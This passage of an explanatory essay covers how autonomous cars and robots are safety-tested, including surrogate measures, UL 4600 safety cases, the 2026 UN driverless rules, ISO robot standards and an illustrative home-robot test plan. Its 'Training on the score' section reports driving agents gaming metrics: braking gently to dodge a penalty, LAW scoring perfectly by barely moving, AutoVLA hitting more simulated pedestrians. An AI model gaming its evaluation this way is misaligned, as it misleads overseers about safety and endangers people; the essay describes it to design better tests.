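The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. That is plausible when the crash comes from following too closely, but not when it comes from a software fault. Suppose a car leaves two seconds to spare in 9,999 encounters with pedestrians, then fails to detect the person in the next one. The first 9,999 encounters would have given no sign of the danger.

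Even for ordinary conflicts, the right measure depends on the situation. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources and concludes that no surrogate measure is valid everywhere. Simple time to collision suits cars travelling in line, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. Post-encroachment time suits crossing pedestrians, but it can be measured only after the encounter, too late for a car to act on it.

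### Fewer conflicts, more crashes

Suppose two driving agents have these records:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per million km | 200 | 100 |
| Share of conflicts that end in a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Crashes per million km | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Agent B has half as many conflicts as Agent A but crashes 2.5 times as often. Perhaps A often gets a little too close to other cars and then brakes well, while B keeps its distance but reacts poorly when somebody cuts in.

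Correcting the mistake using crash counts would take a long time. Over 100 million kilometres, A would average two crashes and B five, but by chance B would still have no more crashes than A about one time in six.

Comparing two agents by their conflict counts is valid only if a similar share of each agent's conflicts end in a crash. This share can vary even among human drivers. *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* reports that the ratio of hard-braking events to crashes differs notably between peak hours, quieter periods and night. The share could differ much more between a person and a machine, or after a software update that changes how a car reacts.

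Testers can estimate part of the share directly by staging the same conflicts for both agents. If B hits the dummy five times as often as A once a conflict has begun, B's low conflict count is not enough to show that it is safer. This is another reason to test anticipation and reaction separately.

### Training on the score

Developers can build surrogate measures into the software. Salah and colleagues describe controllers that use them as goals or limits when planning a vehicle's path. This may well prevent crashes, but it also weakens the measure as evidence, because the car is designed to score well on it.

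If a developer penalises a driving model for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, the model could learn to slow down earlier, as the developer wants, or it could learn to brake gently in emergencies. The car that approached the child behind the van at 10 metres per second stopped in time because it braked at 7 metres per second squared. If it had braked at 3, it would have avoided the penalty but hit the child at about 6.3 metres per second.

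It is hard to find clear cases of a company raising a safety score without improving safety in order to get a product approved, but training experiments show how this can happen even without a dishonest developer. LAW earned its perfect score for slowing in advance by hardly moving, and AutoVLA hit more simulated pedestrians after the training that had improved its plans. Managers can make the same mistake. *Safety Performance Indicators*, guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that irrelevant indicators divert attention from real hazards.

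Three safeguards would help:

- **Held-out disturbances.** Testers keep some obstacles, faults and timings secret and change them for each release. A robot that has merely learned to slow down for a particular trolley will then fail when a folding screen hides the doorway.
- **Independent testers.** Outsiders choose the disturbances and measure the results with their own sensors. A car's log can't contain a close call with a pedestrian it never detected, but a roadside sensor could record one.
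- **Limits on obstruction.** A robot fails if it takes much longer than necessary when there is no hazard, or if it blocks people's way. This would have caught LAW.

None of these would necessarily reveal the problem with the car that brakes too gently. It passes the braking test under any disturbance, whoever runs the test, and it doesn't obstruct anyone. Testers would find the problem only by also recording whether the car hit the dummy, so a process measure should never replace the record of harm from the same runs.

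### Indicators that cannot offset harm

If an evaluator averages process scores with injury rates, quick recoveries from dropped cups can offset injuries in a robot's overall score. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, offers a way to avoid this. A company writes a safety case, a structured argument that uses claims and evidence to show that its product is safe. It attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim is false.

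For the hospital robot, one claim might be that it can always stop for a person coming out of a hidden doorway. The indicator could be the share of passes on which its stopping distance was longer than the distance it could see, with a threshold of one in 1,000. If the robot exceeds the threshold, the hospital has to slow it down or keep it out of the corridor until the developers fix the problem. A good record on the stairs can't make up for a failure here, because the safety case needs both claims to be true. This fits Koopman and Widen's definition of safety as meeting every constraint.

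*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the UL 4600 standard treats lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators record past incidents, while leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, are supposed to warn of incidents before they happen. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it strongly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what then happened, and recalibrating them. A company that did this would repeatedly check whether its process measures predict harm.

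Ratiu and colleagues also list ways the system can fail. A claim may be false even though its indicator shows no problem, and a warning may come too late for anyone to respond. They propose indicators that monitor the other indicators, including one that would trigger whenever a serious loss occurred but no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. That would be useful, though the company would learn of the gap only after the loss.

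The thresholds are the weak point. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard does not define pass or fail criteria, so a company could choose a threshold that its robot is sure to meet. An outside reviewer would have to ask why the company chose one failure in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000.

The United Nations has adopted a similar approach for driverless vehicles. A UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the regulations should enter into force about a month later. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and a safety case. Their vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent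 human, record safety data, and be monitored continuously in service.

In-service monitoring could supply the data that process measures need, since it links what vehicles do on ordinary trips to the harm they later cause. This requires manufacturers to report margins from uneventful driving as well as incidents, and California mostly does not require them to report those margins. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning and not definitive validation of the technology.

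### Standards for mobile and humanoid robots

The UN regulation covers road vehicles. UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) names delivery robots only as something that may need a category of its own in future. Indoor robots come under standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which divide them by type and place of use:

| Standard | What it covers | Gap |
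|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes self-balancing robots |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Does not cover the risks of moving around |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Does not cover industrial settings |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Self-balancing industrial robots, including legged ones | Does not cover homes |

The first three gaps come from ISO's proposal for the new standard. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine is fixed in place or stays upright without effort, neither of which is true of a humanoid.

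By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by working group participant Novanta, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard may not be finished until mid-2028. China has moved faster. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade website RobotToday, describes China as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids.

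ISO is also updating its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, which is more relevant to home robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the proposed update because it sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Companies that sell home robots will therefore have to choose many of their own tests and pass marks.

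### A test plan for a home robot

Suppose the company's robot has wheels and one arm, carries dishes and hot drinks, and calls remote staff when it gets stuck. An independent laboratory could use the following plan, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| Part | Disturbance | Quantity recorded | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | An adult- or child-sized dummy moves into the robot's path or reaches for its arm, 3,000 times | Contact force, and any spill on the dummy | One contact or spill that could injure a person |
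| Anticipation | Furniture hides a doorway on 300 runs, and nobody comes out | The distance at which the robot could see a person, minus its stopping distance | A result below zero on any run |
| Recovery | A tester knocks a cup of lukewarm water out of the gripper, 200 times | Whether the robot reaches a safe state within 30 seconds and stays in it for a minute | More than 10 failures |
| Saturation | Many robots ask for help at once, until the staff can't keep up | The longest time any robot waits in a doorway or holding something hot | More than one minute |

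The robot must pass all four parts, and the laboratory does not calculate a total score.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without an injurious contact give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of such contacts. Requiring this result is strict, because a robot with a true rate of one in 10,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time, but it is not strict enough for a large launch. If each home has one such encounter a year, 10,000 robots at the upper bound would injure ten people a year. The company could start with 100 homes, where the same rate means one injury in ten years, and expand as evidence accumulates. An ISO working group deals with biomechanical data on contact between people and robots, which could help the laboratory decide how much force is too much.

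In the anticipation test, 300 runs without an unsafe pass put the rate of unsafe passes below 1%. As in the trolley test, the laboratory repeats the runs with the furniture against a blank wall, and the robot fails if it slows as much there as at the doorway. It also fails if it takes more than 25% longer than an agreed reference time when the doorway is clear. This limit stops the developers from passing the test by making the robot slow everywhere.

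The recovery test counts every knock, so a robot gains nothing by giving up. Leaving the cup on the floor and calling for help counts as a safe state if nobody is likely to trip over it. The robot earns no credit for picking up cups it dropped without being knocked. The laboratory counts those drops separately on undisturbed runs, and under the limit on harm, it can't release the robot if one of them could have scalded somebody.

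To test saturation, real staff answer the robots' requests for help, and the laboratory doesn't tell the staff or the developers what will cause the surge in requests. The cause might be a failed software update one year and an internet outage the next. The one-minute limit applies no matter how many robots are waiting. A robot can meet the limit by putting down the hot drink and moving out of the doorway before it asks for help.

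After release, the company records the same margins from a random sample of ordinary runs and reports every injury. The laboratory then checks whether robot models with smaller margins at doorways hit more people there. If there are enough collisions to tell and they don't, the laboratory should replace the anticipation measure but keep the limit on harm.
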